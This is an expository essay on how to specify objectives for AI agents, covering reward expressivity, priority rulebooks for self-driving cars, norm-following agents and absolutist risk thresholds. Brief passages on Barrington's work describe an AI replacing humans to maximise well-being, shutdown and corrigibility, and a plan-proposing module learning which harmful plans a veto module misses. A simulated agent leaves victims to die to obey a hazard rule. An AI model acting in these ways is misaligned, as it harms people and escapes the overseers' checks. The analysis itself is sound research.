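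Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express requirements that violate independence or continuity, because the preferences it produces satisfy those axioms. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Engineers call this a constrained problem, and it is a natural way to write a safety rule. Suppose a hospital tells its robot to save as much time as possible while disturbing patients on at most 10% of trips. Going through the ward saves four minutes and always disturbs someone, while the long corridor saves nothing and disturbs no one. The corridor is better because the ward breaks the limit. Now replace each option with a 5% chance of that option and a 95% chance of the corridor. The corridor option is unchanged, but the ward option now disturbs patients on only 5% of trips, which is within the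 limit, and saves 0.2 minutes on average, so it is better than the corridor. Independence forbids this reversal because both options were mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion.

The 10% rule also violates continuity. The robot's best permitted plan is to go through the ward on exactly 10% of trips. Any further chance of going through the ward breaks the limit and makes the plan worse than always taking the corridor. So no mixture of the best plan and the ward is exactly as good as the corridor.

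Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if it remembers the first number. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding memory. Memory fixes the agent's behaviour in the example, but the ranking as a whole also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but it may prefer a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Independence rules this out because the second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed equally with 0.

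The more reason we have to accept the axioms, the more these results count against the requirements rather than against rewards. A defender of independence could say that disturbing a patient does some harm, which the hospital should subtract from the robot's score. But the robot would then disturb more patients whenever time became more valuable, which a manager who set a 10% limit may have wanted to prevent.

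### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares Markov rewards with 16 alternatives. For all 289 ordered pairs of methods, it establishes whether the first can express the second, meaning that in every finite environment the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The most expressive methods can rank policies in almost any way, but the researchers suspect that no algorithm can optimise them efficiently in general. Several of the more practical methods can each express something that the others can't.

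One of the practical methods is *linear temporal logic*, which states requirements with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy's score is the probability that its history will satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is "never prop the fire door open", and a robot that runs forever props the door open with probability *p* on each trip. The robot scores 1 if *p* is 0, but it scores 0 if *p* is even slightly above 0, because it will eventually prop the door open. A discounted reward can't reproduce this sudden drop, because it changes gradually with *p*. The drop isn't always desirable, though, since a robot that props the door open once a century scores no better than one that does so every hour. In a deterministic environment, a formula can't put three deterministic policies in strict order, because each policy scores either 0 or 1.

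Subramani and colleagues also examine thresholds. Suppose a hospital wants at least half of its deliveries to arrive on time and doesn't care about improvement beyond that. A policy that is always on time is then as good as one that is on time half the time, and both are better than one that is always late. If on-time and late histories have utilities *f* and *g*, the first two policies are equally good only if *f* = ½*f* + ½*g*, which means *f* = *g*. But then always being late would be just as good, so no assignment of utilities to histories can express the threshold.

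Some rankings can't be represented by numbers, even if each policy can have any score. Subramani and colleagues use the example of a lexicographic ordering, which systems that rank rules by priority also use. An agent makes two choices in a row, taking the preferred action with probability *x* at the first and *y* at the second. Policies with a higher *x* rank higher, and *y* only breaks ties.

Suppose a function *f*(*x*, *y*) gave every policy a score that matched this ranking. For any fixed *x*, the score rises as *y* goes from 0 to 1, so the scores for that *x* lie in the interval from *f*(*x*, 0) to *f*(*x*, 1). Every score for a larger *x* must be above this interval, so the intervals for different values of *x* never overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so we can match every *x* with a different fraction. But a numbered list can include all the fractions, and it can't include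 all the values of *x* between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions, so *f* can't exist.

The proof depends on probabilities varying continuously. If the agent could use only whole percentages, the score 1,000*x* + *y* would reproduce the ranking, because each extra percentage point of *x* adds 10 and *y* never adds more than 1. Even with continuous probabilities, in any one finite environment, a large enough weight on the first criterion gives the same best policies as the lexicographic ordering. But the rest of the ranking is still wrong, and the weight needed depends on the environment. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to avoid injuries first and save time second, and approximates this by counting each injury as 1,000 lost minutes. If the faster of two routes saves six minutes but raises the chance of injury by 1 in 100, the added risk counts as 10 lost minutes and the robot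 takes the safer route. But if the added risk is only 1 in 10,000, it counts as a tenth of a minute, so the robot takes the faster route.

### Best policies without a reward

An agent can act on a ranking that cannot be rewritten as a reward function, as long as the ranking has a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which a policy can use the whole history. It defines a policy as optimal if, after every history that could arise, continuing to follow it is at least as good as switching to any other policy.

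Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In the counterexample, including a particular action raises a plan's rank if an early event is sure to have happened, and lowers it if the event is still uncertain. While the event is uncertain, the best plan avoids the action even in the case where the event occurs. Once the event has occurred, the best plan takes the action, so no policy is best at both times.

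The missing condition is *consistency*, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Full independence also requires the reverse, so that mixing can't turn a strict preference into a tie. Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy. They construct the policy backwards, choosing the best last action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on to the start. Consistency ensures that improving what the agent does after one history never makes the whole policy worse.

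Two rankings that matter for safety have an optimal policy but can't be expressed as a reward function. One is the lexicographic ordering, which satisfies independence but violates continuity. The other, for unacceptable risk, ranks plans with no chance of disaster by expected value and places all other plans below them, ordered from the lowest chance of disaster to the highest. This ranking is consistent but violates full independence. For example, a good safe plan ranks above a mediocre safe plan, but the two rank equally once each is mixed with the same chance of disaster.

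The theorem doesn't apply to the 10% limit on disturbances because that limit isn't consistent. A robot might plan ten trips and choose one at random to go through the ward. When that trip comes, it is certain to disturb someone, which exceeds the limit if the robot considers only what lies ahead. To carry out its plan, the robot has to remember that this trip was one of ten.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, find a similar difference between lexicographic and constrained objectives. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1950s result that without continuity, a utility becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. They identify a simple condition under which the agent needs two rewards instead of one, and describe all such rewards for preferences that don't depend on the past. Optimal policies for these rewards keep many useful properties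 of ordinary reward maximisation that constrained problems lose. Designers who need more than one reward therefore have some reason to prefer an order of priority to a set of limits, although a limit may be closer to what they want.

### Expressing the wrong requirement

A method for stating objectives can be expressive enough to capture a requirement without helping designers choose the right objective. The number of minutes saved is a valid Markov reward, but a robot that maximises it will go through the fire door. More expressive methods can also make a mistake harder to outweigh. Suppose a hospital puts minimising infection risk first and making deliveries second, and every trip carries a tiny risk of infection. The robot's best policy is then to stay in the pharmacy, however many patients go without medicine. With a single reward that heavily penalised infections, a large enough benefit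 to patients could still justify a trip.

Designers also have to state the task before anyone can translate it into a reward function. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, which a person could sort by hand into acceptable and unacceptable ones. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million. Designers of realistic systems therefore have to define a ranking through general rules or infer it from a sample of human judgements.

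## Ranking action sequences by rules in order of priority

General rules let designers rank action sequences that nobody has listed. The best-developed method comes from automated driving, where a car has to obey traffic law, avoid harm and fit in with local drivers, and often can't do all three at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

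### Rulebooks

In this method, a *rule* is a function that measures how badly a history breaks a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. The choice of measure matters most when the agent has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule gave a score of 1 for any speeding, a car that had sped up to avoid a crash could not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed.

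A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with priorities between some or all of them. One history is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-priority rule less badly. If chance plays no part, the rulebook ranks action sequences in the same way.

Suppose a hospital gives its robot three rules and counts a missing delivery as an hour's wait.

| Action sequence | Fire door left open | Patients disturbed | Minutes until delivery |
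|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ward | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Fire door | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If the fire-door rule has priority over the disturbance rule, and the disturbance rule over the lateness rule, the order from best to worst is corridor, staying put, ward, fire door. Only the fire-door route breaks the first rule, and of the other options only the ward route breaks the second. The lateness rule then places the corridor above staying put. The ranking is an ordinary lexicographic one because, for every pair of rules here, one has priority over the other.

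If the hospital sets no priority between the fire door and disturbance, but puts both above lateness, the corridor still comes first and staying put second. The ward and fire-door routes can no longer be ranked against each other, since each breaks a rule that the other obeys. With no priorities at all, the only ranking left is that the corridor beats staying put, because it is quicker and no worse in any other respect.

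### Changing the priorities

The same three rules give very different rankings when their priorities change.

| Priorities, highest first | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Fire door, disturbance, lateness | Corridor, staying put, ward, fire door |
| Disturbance, fire door, lateness | Corridor, staying put, fire door, ward |
| Fire door, lateness, disturbance | Ward, corridor, staying put, fire door |
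| Disturbance, lateness, fire door | Fire door, corridor, staying put, ward |
| Lateness, then the others in either order | Fire door, ward, corridor, staying put |

None of these is the hospital manager's ranking, which was corridor, ward, fire door, staying put. The manager cares a great deal about whether the medicine arrives in reasonable time, and hardly at all about minutes saved beyond that. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold below which further improvement doesn't count. With a threshold of ten minutes, the lateness score becomes max(minutes − 10, 0), which is 50 for staying put and 0 for the other three. Putting this rule first, the fire door rule second and the disturbance rule third gives the manager's ranking.

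Thresholds can also change what a car does in an emergency. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car approaches people on a pavement and can hold its speed, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop, or hold its speed while moving one metre out of its lane. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and keeping to the lane ranks second, above traffic flow and passenger comfort. If someone is certain to step out, only the last two options avoid a collision, and the car brakes to a stop because lane keeping outranks comfort. If the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre, the car moves over instead. When the car can't tell whether anyone will step out, the choice also depends on how it measures risk.

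Designers can settle priorities gradually. They can set a priority between two uncompared rules, merge rules of equal rank into one (for instance as a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already contains. A national regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook for manufacturers to fill in. Censi and colleagues think public debate should determine the priorities concerning safety and liability, since nearly all of them are open to dispute, apart from human safety at the top.

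Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Large sets of rules are hard to maintain because a small change to one rule can mean revising many others. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) propose using a language model to break a goal into conditions, merge duplicates and translate the result into logic. Software then checks the new rules for contradictions with the existing ones. They have tried a prototype on two driving scenarios. Priorities are still needed after these checks, because rules that are consistent in general can conflict on a particular road.

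### How planners use the rules

A planner has to find a good action sequence among too many to list. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, sort the rules into classes and put the classes in a total order. Their planner first looks for a route that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-priority class, then the second-lowest, then both, and so on in the order of binary counting. It stops at the first combination that allows a route, and keeps the remaining violations small.

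In one simulated scene, the car had to pass a parked vehicle that stuck out into its lane while another vehicle drove alongside. The car could not keep the required distances at the minimum speed, so the planner relaxed the minimum-speed rule and produced a route with a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1. A route that the researchers drew by hand broke only the same rule but scored 0.682, so it failed their test, which rejects any route if the planner can find a better one. They acknowledge that the test could reject too many routes, since the alternative need only be very slightly better, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

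A second version of the planner could see only 20 metres ahead. The car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there, because lane keeping outranked the minimum speed. The researchers had to move the parked vehicle slightly to let the car past. They noted that a rule about reaching the destination would have made this unnecessary.

Later planners differ in how they search and in how much they can guarantee. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks routes only by which rules they satisfy: first those that satisfy all of them, then those that break only the lowest-priority rule, and so on. Two routes that break the same rules share a rank, even if one breaks them much more severely. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares its planner with one that handles the rules one at a time, with the same number of search steps for each. In a simulated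 traffic jam, a vehicle cut in ahead of the car and braked. The new planner moved the car into a free lane and passed, while the other kept it behind the vehicle. Neither planner is guaranteed to find the best route in the time available, so they can behave differently even with the same rulebook.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a planner that chooses a policy by applying rules in order of priority. Starting with the top rule, it keeps the policies that meet the rule's threshold or, if none do, those that come closest. It then does the same with the next rule. When time runs out, it reports a limit on how far the chosen policy could be from the best one at each priority level. This guarantee holds only if the designers know how much a small change in policy can alter each rule's score. The planner also needs a total ordering of the rules, so designers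 must first settle any open priorities. Whichever way they settle them, the best policy under the new ordering is one that no other policy beats under the original rulebook.

Most of this evidence consists of violation scores in simulated scenes that the researchers chose. It shows that planners can follow a ranking of rules, but not that the ranking would reduce accidents.

### Temporal logic and acceptable regions

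Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic. For the hospital robot, the requirement might be:

always (fire door shut) and always (patients undisturbed) and eventually (medicine delivered)

The corridor route satisfies the whole formula, while each of the other three courses breaks one part. A single formula like this can't distinguish between these failures, and Wongpiromsarn criticises methods that combine all requirements in one formula for ignoring differences in importance. A rulebook can instead make each part a separate rule with its own priority. Some versions of the logic measure how far a history is from satisfying a formula, which gave Xiao and colleagues the idea for their violation scores.

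All the rules in their study begin with an implied "always". An agent can satisfy many such rules by standing still, so designers also need an "eventually" rule with a high enough priority for the agent to get anything done.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, combine rules with an objective. Norms mark out an *acceptable region* AR of situations and actions, and a value function *v* measures how good each action is. In situation *s*, the agent takes the acceptable action with the highest value:

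a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), over actions a with (s, a) in AR

If the hospital forbids both open fire doors and disturbances, the acceptable region contains taking the corridor and staying put. An agent that values early delivery takes the corridor. An agent that follows norms but has no values, which Sileno and Zurek call purely deontic, might do either. A purely consequentialist agent has no forbidden actions, so it goes through the fire door.

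The designers must also decide how to treat actions that no norm mentions. Under a permissive default, everything is acceptable unless a norm forbids it, so the robot may call the lift away from a patient on the way to surgery. Under a restrictive default, only actions that a norm permits or requires are acceptable. The robot then leaves the lift alone, but it also can't use a harmless new route until someone approves it.

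Pursuing an objective within an acceptable region works like following a rulebook with two levels, as long as the region isn't empty. This approach suits designers who consider all violations equally unacceptable, but it doesn't specify which norm the agent should break if it has to break one. Sileno and Zurek offer a conceptual sketch and have not tested it on an agent.

### An agent that swaps its next action

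Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, did test a deontic agent, in a simulation where a user sends a rescue vehicle to a particular victim. The agent starts with a list of actions that would complete the task. Before each one, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the state that the next action would lead to.
2. It predicts the states that the other available actions would lead to.
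3. If one of those states is normatively better, it swaps in the action that leads there. Otherwise it keeps the original action.
4. It leaves the rest of the list unchanged.

The only norm in the tests was to stay out of hazard zones. A utilitarian agent scored states instead, adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracting 100 for each death and further points for time and exposure to hazards. It left its route to pick up a nearby victim whenever this raised the score. An "amoral" agent went straight to the assigned victim and ignored everything else.

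Each agent ran on 1,000 random maps of 20 by 20 cells, with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. A victim who waited more than 45 time units was lost. When entering a hazard cell took extra time, the deontic agent rescued the assigned victim in 81.3% of runs and the amoral agent in 72.6%, while the utilitarian agent had the lowest rate. When hazards took no extra time, the rates were 81.1% for the deontic agent, 100% for the amoral agent and 63.3% for the utilitarian agent. The deontic agent never entered a hazard zone.

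The deontic agent's lead over the utilitarian agent is weak evidence that norms work better than scores. The utilitarian agent lost assigned victims because it stopped for others, which the deontic agent wasn't allowed to do. A "dutiful" agent that avoided hazards, and made a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time, matched the deontic agent's rate. When hazards caused no delay, it also rescued 1.54 people per run, compared with 1.36 for an agent that avoided hazards but made detours without this check.

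The comparison with the amoral agent is more informative. When hazards caused no delay, the agent that obeyed the norm lost 19% of its assigned victims. The study doesn't break these losses down, but the hazard zones probably explain most of them. Five zones of 16 cells cover 20% of the map, or about 18% on average if they can overlap, so roughly that share of randomly placed victims would be inside one. The agent could always find a normatively better action than driving in, such as turning away. If this explanation is right, the agent left people to die to obey a rule about where to drive. The explanation also suggests that the lack of replanning did little harm in these tests, though changing single actions can leave a plan half finished.

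### When every option breaks a rule

If the hospital closes the corridor for repairs, every remaining course breaks one of the robot's three rules. If the hospital also requires delivery and forbids breaking the other two rules, the acceptable region is empty, which Sileno and Zurek call an unresolved normative conflict. They propose adding rules that override some norms in that situation until at least one action is acceptable. The agent's values would guide the choice of overrides, for example by allowing one only if it prevents enough harm.

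A rulebook needs no such repair. Censi and colleagues deliberately left out any notion of an impossible option, because an agent on the road has to do something even when all its choices are terrible, so it takes the best one available. If the rule about the fire door ranks above the rule about disturbing patients, and that rule ranks above the one about lateness, the robot stays in the pharmacy and the patient goes without medicine. It would stay there even if the ward route disturbed one patient for a second and the missing medicine were vital, because under strict priority the slightest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one.

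Censi and colleagues showed how much the order of rules can matter in a collision. They gave a car's planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, when the car needed about 13 metres to stop. If the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, since this gave it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault had priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. The people in the vehicles might not want that priority, though a regulator concerned with liability might.

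Designers can soften strict priority with a threshold, so that the agent ignores small breaches, but a breach just over the threshold still gets full priority. Suppose the top rule forbids being more than ten minutes late, the ward is closed and taking the corridor would make the robot eleven minutes late. The robot will then prop open the fire door to avoid exceeding the limit by one minute. Designers can also split a rule by severity, with "no patient misses a vital dose" at the top and ordinary lateness at the bottom. This works for the levels of severity they anticipate.

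They can also merge two rules and set an exchange rate between them. If disturbing a patient counts as 20 minutes of delay, the ward route scores 25 and staying put scores 60, so the robot goes through the ward when the corridor is closed. The merged rule is an ordinary objective, and a long enough delay can justify disturbing any number of patients. The hospital can still keep the fire-door rule above it. For each pair of rules, the hospital has to decide whether any breach of the lower one could be bad enough to justify breaking the higher one.

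## Absolute prohibitions, risk and long sequences of actions

Under an absolute prohibition, no breach of a lower rule, however bad, can justify the banned action. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues on safety grounds for training such prohibitions into AI systems. It doesn't assume that any action is wrong regardless of its consequences.

### What outright bans could prevent

A ban can act as a failsafe against a faulty objective. Suppose a hospital's AI could cut off the oxygen to a ward. Its designers think there is one chance in a million that they would approve if they knew all the facts, and one in a thousand that its objective is faulty enough to recommend this. If the objective does recommend it, a fault is about a thousand times more likely than a good reason. The designers can work this out beforehand, so they should forbid the action. This reasoning is strong for mass killing,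 Barrington's example, but weak for actions that are sometimes right, such as propping open a fire door.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe while pursuing exactly the objective its designers intended. Barrington imagines future beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Resources that keep a hundred people happy might support a million of these beings, each ten times happier, so an AI that maximised well-being would have reason to replace us. Designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more, but if that belief is false, the AI may find evidence against it or draw strange conclusions from it. It might decide that humans are valuable because of their DNA, and replace people with many unfeeling creatures with human DNA. An AI with an absolute duty not to kill could believe that replacing humans would be an improvement and still refuse to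 do it.

Bans would also make it safer for an AI to keep learning after its release. Reinforcement learning systems learn partly by trying actions that may not be the best, and some actions are too harmful to try even once. Practice in a simulator helps, but no simulator matches the world exactly. The most harmful actions are very unlikely to be the best ones, so forbidding them does little to reduce the system's performance.

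The remaining benefit Barrington describes is *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Earlier proposals tried to make an AI exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, which Barrington considers almost impossible. An AI with absolute duties may prefer to stay on, but it still leaves the switch alone and shuts down when someone presses it, because it has a duty to do both.

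Designers would still have to word the bans well and get the AI to adopt them, as Barrington acknowledges. For example, an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. Barrington sketches two training methods but reports no experiments. One punishes the AI for taking unacceptable risks, such as prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when they turn out well. The other pairs a module that proposes actions with one that vetoes those too likely to break a duty. The first module would learn not to propose plans that the second vetoes, but it might also learn which harmful plans the second fails to veto.

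### How large a risk to allow

A robot forbidden to kill can never be certain that its trolley won't hit someone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend a ban to risky actions. The first rules out every action that has any chance of causing the banned result. This forbids nearly everything the robot could do, because almost every action has some tiny chance of killing someone. The second rules out only actions certain to cause that result, so the ban almost never applies. The third sets a threshold of risk. The robot may take a risk below the threshold if the benefit is large enough, but no benefit justifies a risk above it.

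A threshold gives workable answers for single actions, but the permitted risks accumulate. If each of *n* independent trips has a probability *p* of breaking the ban, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a threshold of 2% and a risk of 1% per trip, each trip is permitted on its own, but the chance of at least one violation over three trips is about 3%, which exceeds the threshold.

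| Number of trips | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 2.97% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Each trip passes on its own, but any three together fail. Huemer objects that if the robot may make each of two trips whether or not it makes the other, it should be allowed to make both. This condition excludes cases where the actions interact, such as when a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both.

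It's also hard to justify any particular threshold. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house, but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If the chance that you promised is 50%, both options are equally likely to turn out at least as well as an enjoyable game with no promise broken. Painting dominates because it might also keep a promise, while going to the game might break one. At 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching that level and painting only 49%, so neither dominates.

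The threshold in this simple case is therefore 50%. That is very lax for serious wrongs, since a judge could punish someone who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum standard to which stricter principles can be added.

Barrington's method rounds the expected severity of violations instead of limiting their probability. If each death counts as one violation, the agent calculates the expected number of deaths for each option and rounds it to the nearest multiple of a chosen number. It then takes the option with the lowest rounded total, using expected value to break ties. If the chosen number is 0.02, anything below 0.01 rounds to zero. A 0.1% risk of killing one patient then counts as zero deaths, but a 0.1% risk of killing a thousand patients at once counts as one. A limit on probability would treat the two risks alike. Rounding also helps when every option has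 a risk too large to round to zero. If one option is very slightly riskier than another but would cure billions of headaches, both will usually round to the same number, and the agent can choose the cure.

An agent that rounds in this way violates the independence axiom and so doesn't maximise expected value. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, many other people will die unless Ronnie pulls the trigger. If an empty one is next, pulling the trigger only frightens Amber. If a 1% risk of killing one person is small enough to round to zero, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But Ronnie shouldn't pull it if Ronnie knows the next chamber is loaded, because the ban forbids it, or knows it is empty, because that would frighten Amber for no benefit.

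Barrington replies that an absolutist doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes, so violating the axiom isn't irrational by the absolutist's own standards. But the violation gives Ronnie a reason not to check the chamber, and designers are unlikely to want an AI that avoids finding things out so that its prohibitions don't apply.

### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the way risks add up to argue against absolutism. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The absolutist rule is that you may kill a murderer but never an innocent person, and you can't tell whether the skiers know they are endangering anyone.

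If the threshold is 10% and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent, you should shoot the first skier, and you should shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so you must not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that you might be a good enough shot to hit both skiers with one bullet. This looks like a single action with a 17% risk, yet it would be strange if you were allowed to shoot both only by using two bullets.

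Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied that the threshold view survives if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, which is below the threshold. No one faces a 17% chance, so you may shoot both.

Huemer tests a rule of this kind on the case of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it would take. The threshold is again 10%.

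| Tactic | Innocent deaths | Chance of these deaths | Highest risk to any one innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 1 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Bomb a building | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | 1 million | 100% | 10% |

The soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, a result that Huemer considers absurd. This result would be especially worrying in an AI that serves millions of people, because the AI could cause enormous harm as long as the risk to each person was small. The rule also doesn't help if the risks all fall on the same person, such as a patient whose bed the robot passes a hundred times.

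Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a fixed limit on the riskiness of single acts can't meet a set of reasonable conditions. The limit must allow some risks and forbid others, classify every act as allowed or forbidden, and classify the same conduct the same way however someone describes it. Lee-Stronach also shows that two other kinds of rule can meet these conditions. One is a lexicographic ordering that ranks acts first by expected wrongdoing and then by benefits. It allows risks when every option is risky but, like the ranking that put infection risk first, it can keep the robot in the pharmacy.

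The other rule limits how much benefits can count, on the grounds that the moral value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. Suppose a violation counts as −1,000 and benefits, however large, always count for less than 10. Then no benefit justifies a violation risk of 1% or more. A 0.1% risk counts as −1, so the robot may make a trip with that risk for a benefit worth 5. But the risks of ten such trips add up to −10, which their benefits can't outweigh if the limit applies to all ten trips together. Designers still have to decide whether the robot should judge each trip separately or all of them together.

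### Judging the whole sequence

The obvious remedy is to limit the risk of the whole sequence. Barrington suggests rounding more finely after an agent has taken some risks, so that it may take fewer later, which effectively gives the agent a risk budget. If a robot may run a total risk of 1% over a working life of 50,000 trips, it can take an average risk of about one in five million per trip.

The designers have to decide where a sequence begins and ends. If a robot gets a new 1% risk budget every morning, its chance of at least one violation within a year can reach 97%. If the budget covers its whole working life, it has to predict how many trips lie ahead. A hospital with several robots must also decide whether they share a budget. If each has its own, a robot that has used up its budget could pass the rest of a dangerous plan to another.

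A budget also makes what an agent may do now depend on its past. A robot that took too many risks last month might have to refuse a delivery that another robot could make. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal trials. Jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need stronger evidence than other jurors on the same case. A budget shared by all juries would be worse, because courts would have to stop convicting people, however careful each jury was. If they convicted a million people, each with a 0.01% chance of being innocent, they would punish 100 innocent people on average, which is more than any small budget would allow.

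The robot also has to count past risks that didn't lead to a violation. Suppose each trip carries a 1% risk of a violation, and the robot has made 99 trips without one and is considering a 100th. The chance that the sequence of 100 will contain a violation is now only 1%, because the robot knows that the first 99 trips didn't. If it judges the sequence by what it knows now, it is effectively judging only the next trip. To stay within a risk budget, it needs a record of the risks it took as well as their results.

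Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately and permit a sequence whenever each choice in it is permissible. Shooting both skiers with one bullet then counts as two choices carried out with one movement, so it is allowed. But if you can only shoot both skiers or neither, you face a single choice with a 17% risk, so you have to let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse.

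To show why, Tarsney imagines an agent that saves ten people at a time, each time with a 1% risk of killing an innocent person. Doing this once seems permissible, and it is hard to see why the agent couldn't do it a thousand times over a lifetime. It then seems that the agent could also take all thousand risks at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button that does the same thing. It is hard to object if the master button is the only one, or if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die. But the agent would then be killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which is what the ban was meant to prevent. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object at the point where only the master button is left. The ban would then depend on how designers divide behaviour into choices, which matters for software because it can start thousands of actions with a single command.

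Huemer's solution gives each violation a large but finite weight and multiplies that weight by the violation's probability. A 1% risk then counts a hundredth as much as a certain violation, and a hundred such risks count as much as one certain violation, whether the agent considers them separately or together. The risks add up correctly, but a large enough benefit can justify even a certain violation, so the prohibition is no longer absolute.

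### The paralysis argument

These examples involve risks that an agent can estimate. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, consider effects that nobody can foresee. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. That child will affect other people's lives, including the timing of later conceptions. Over the centuries, the trip may therefore cause many fatal accidents and prevent about as many others.

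An absolute ban on causing death would rule out nearly everything if it covered distant effects. MacAskill and Mogensen need only weaker assumptions, which many opponents of consequentialism accept. They assume that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it or the reasons to do good, but that the reasons to do good yourself are no stronger than the reasons to let it happen. Suppose that doing a harm counts as −3, allowing it as −1, and a benefit as +1 whether you cause it or allow it. If a distant effect is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit, causing it scores ½(−3) + ½(1) = −1, and allowing it scores ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0. An ordinary trip to buy groceries has so many distant effects that the value of the groceries can't outweigh them, so the argument implies that you should do as little as possible.

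MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the assumptions. They compare driving to the supermarket with rolling a pair of magic dice that will earn you a dollar and either kill or save someone. They think anyone who accepts the assumptions should refuse to roll.

One could reply that a person who stays still also affects the distant future, and so does more than merely allow harm. According to *Paper summary*, an online digest of the argument, MacAskill and Mogensen doubt this. They concede that there may be a better way to merely allow what happens, but suspect it would be about as undesirable as paralysis.

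*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) offers a more promising reply. It argues that doing harm is worse than allowing it only if the action raises someone's risk of harm, judged before the action takes place. As far as the driver knows, a trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent any particular distant death as to cause it, so it raises nobody's risk. In the numerical example, causing and allowing a distant harm would then both count as −1, so going out would score the same as staying at home. Speeding past a school would still be worse than failing to stop someone else from doing so. A designer could likewise instruct an AI to disregard distant harms when it can't tell whether its action makes them more or less likely. But a more capable AI could tell in more cases, so it would have more duties.

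MacAskill and Mogensen suggest another way to avoid paralysis, which is for people to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future. This would be an odd solution for designers who had introduced prohibitions to stop an AI from pursuing distant goals at any cost.

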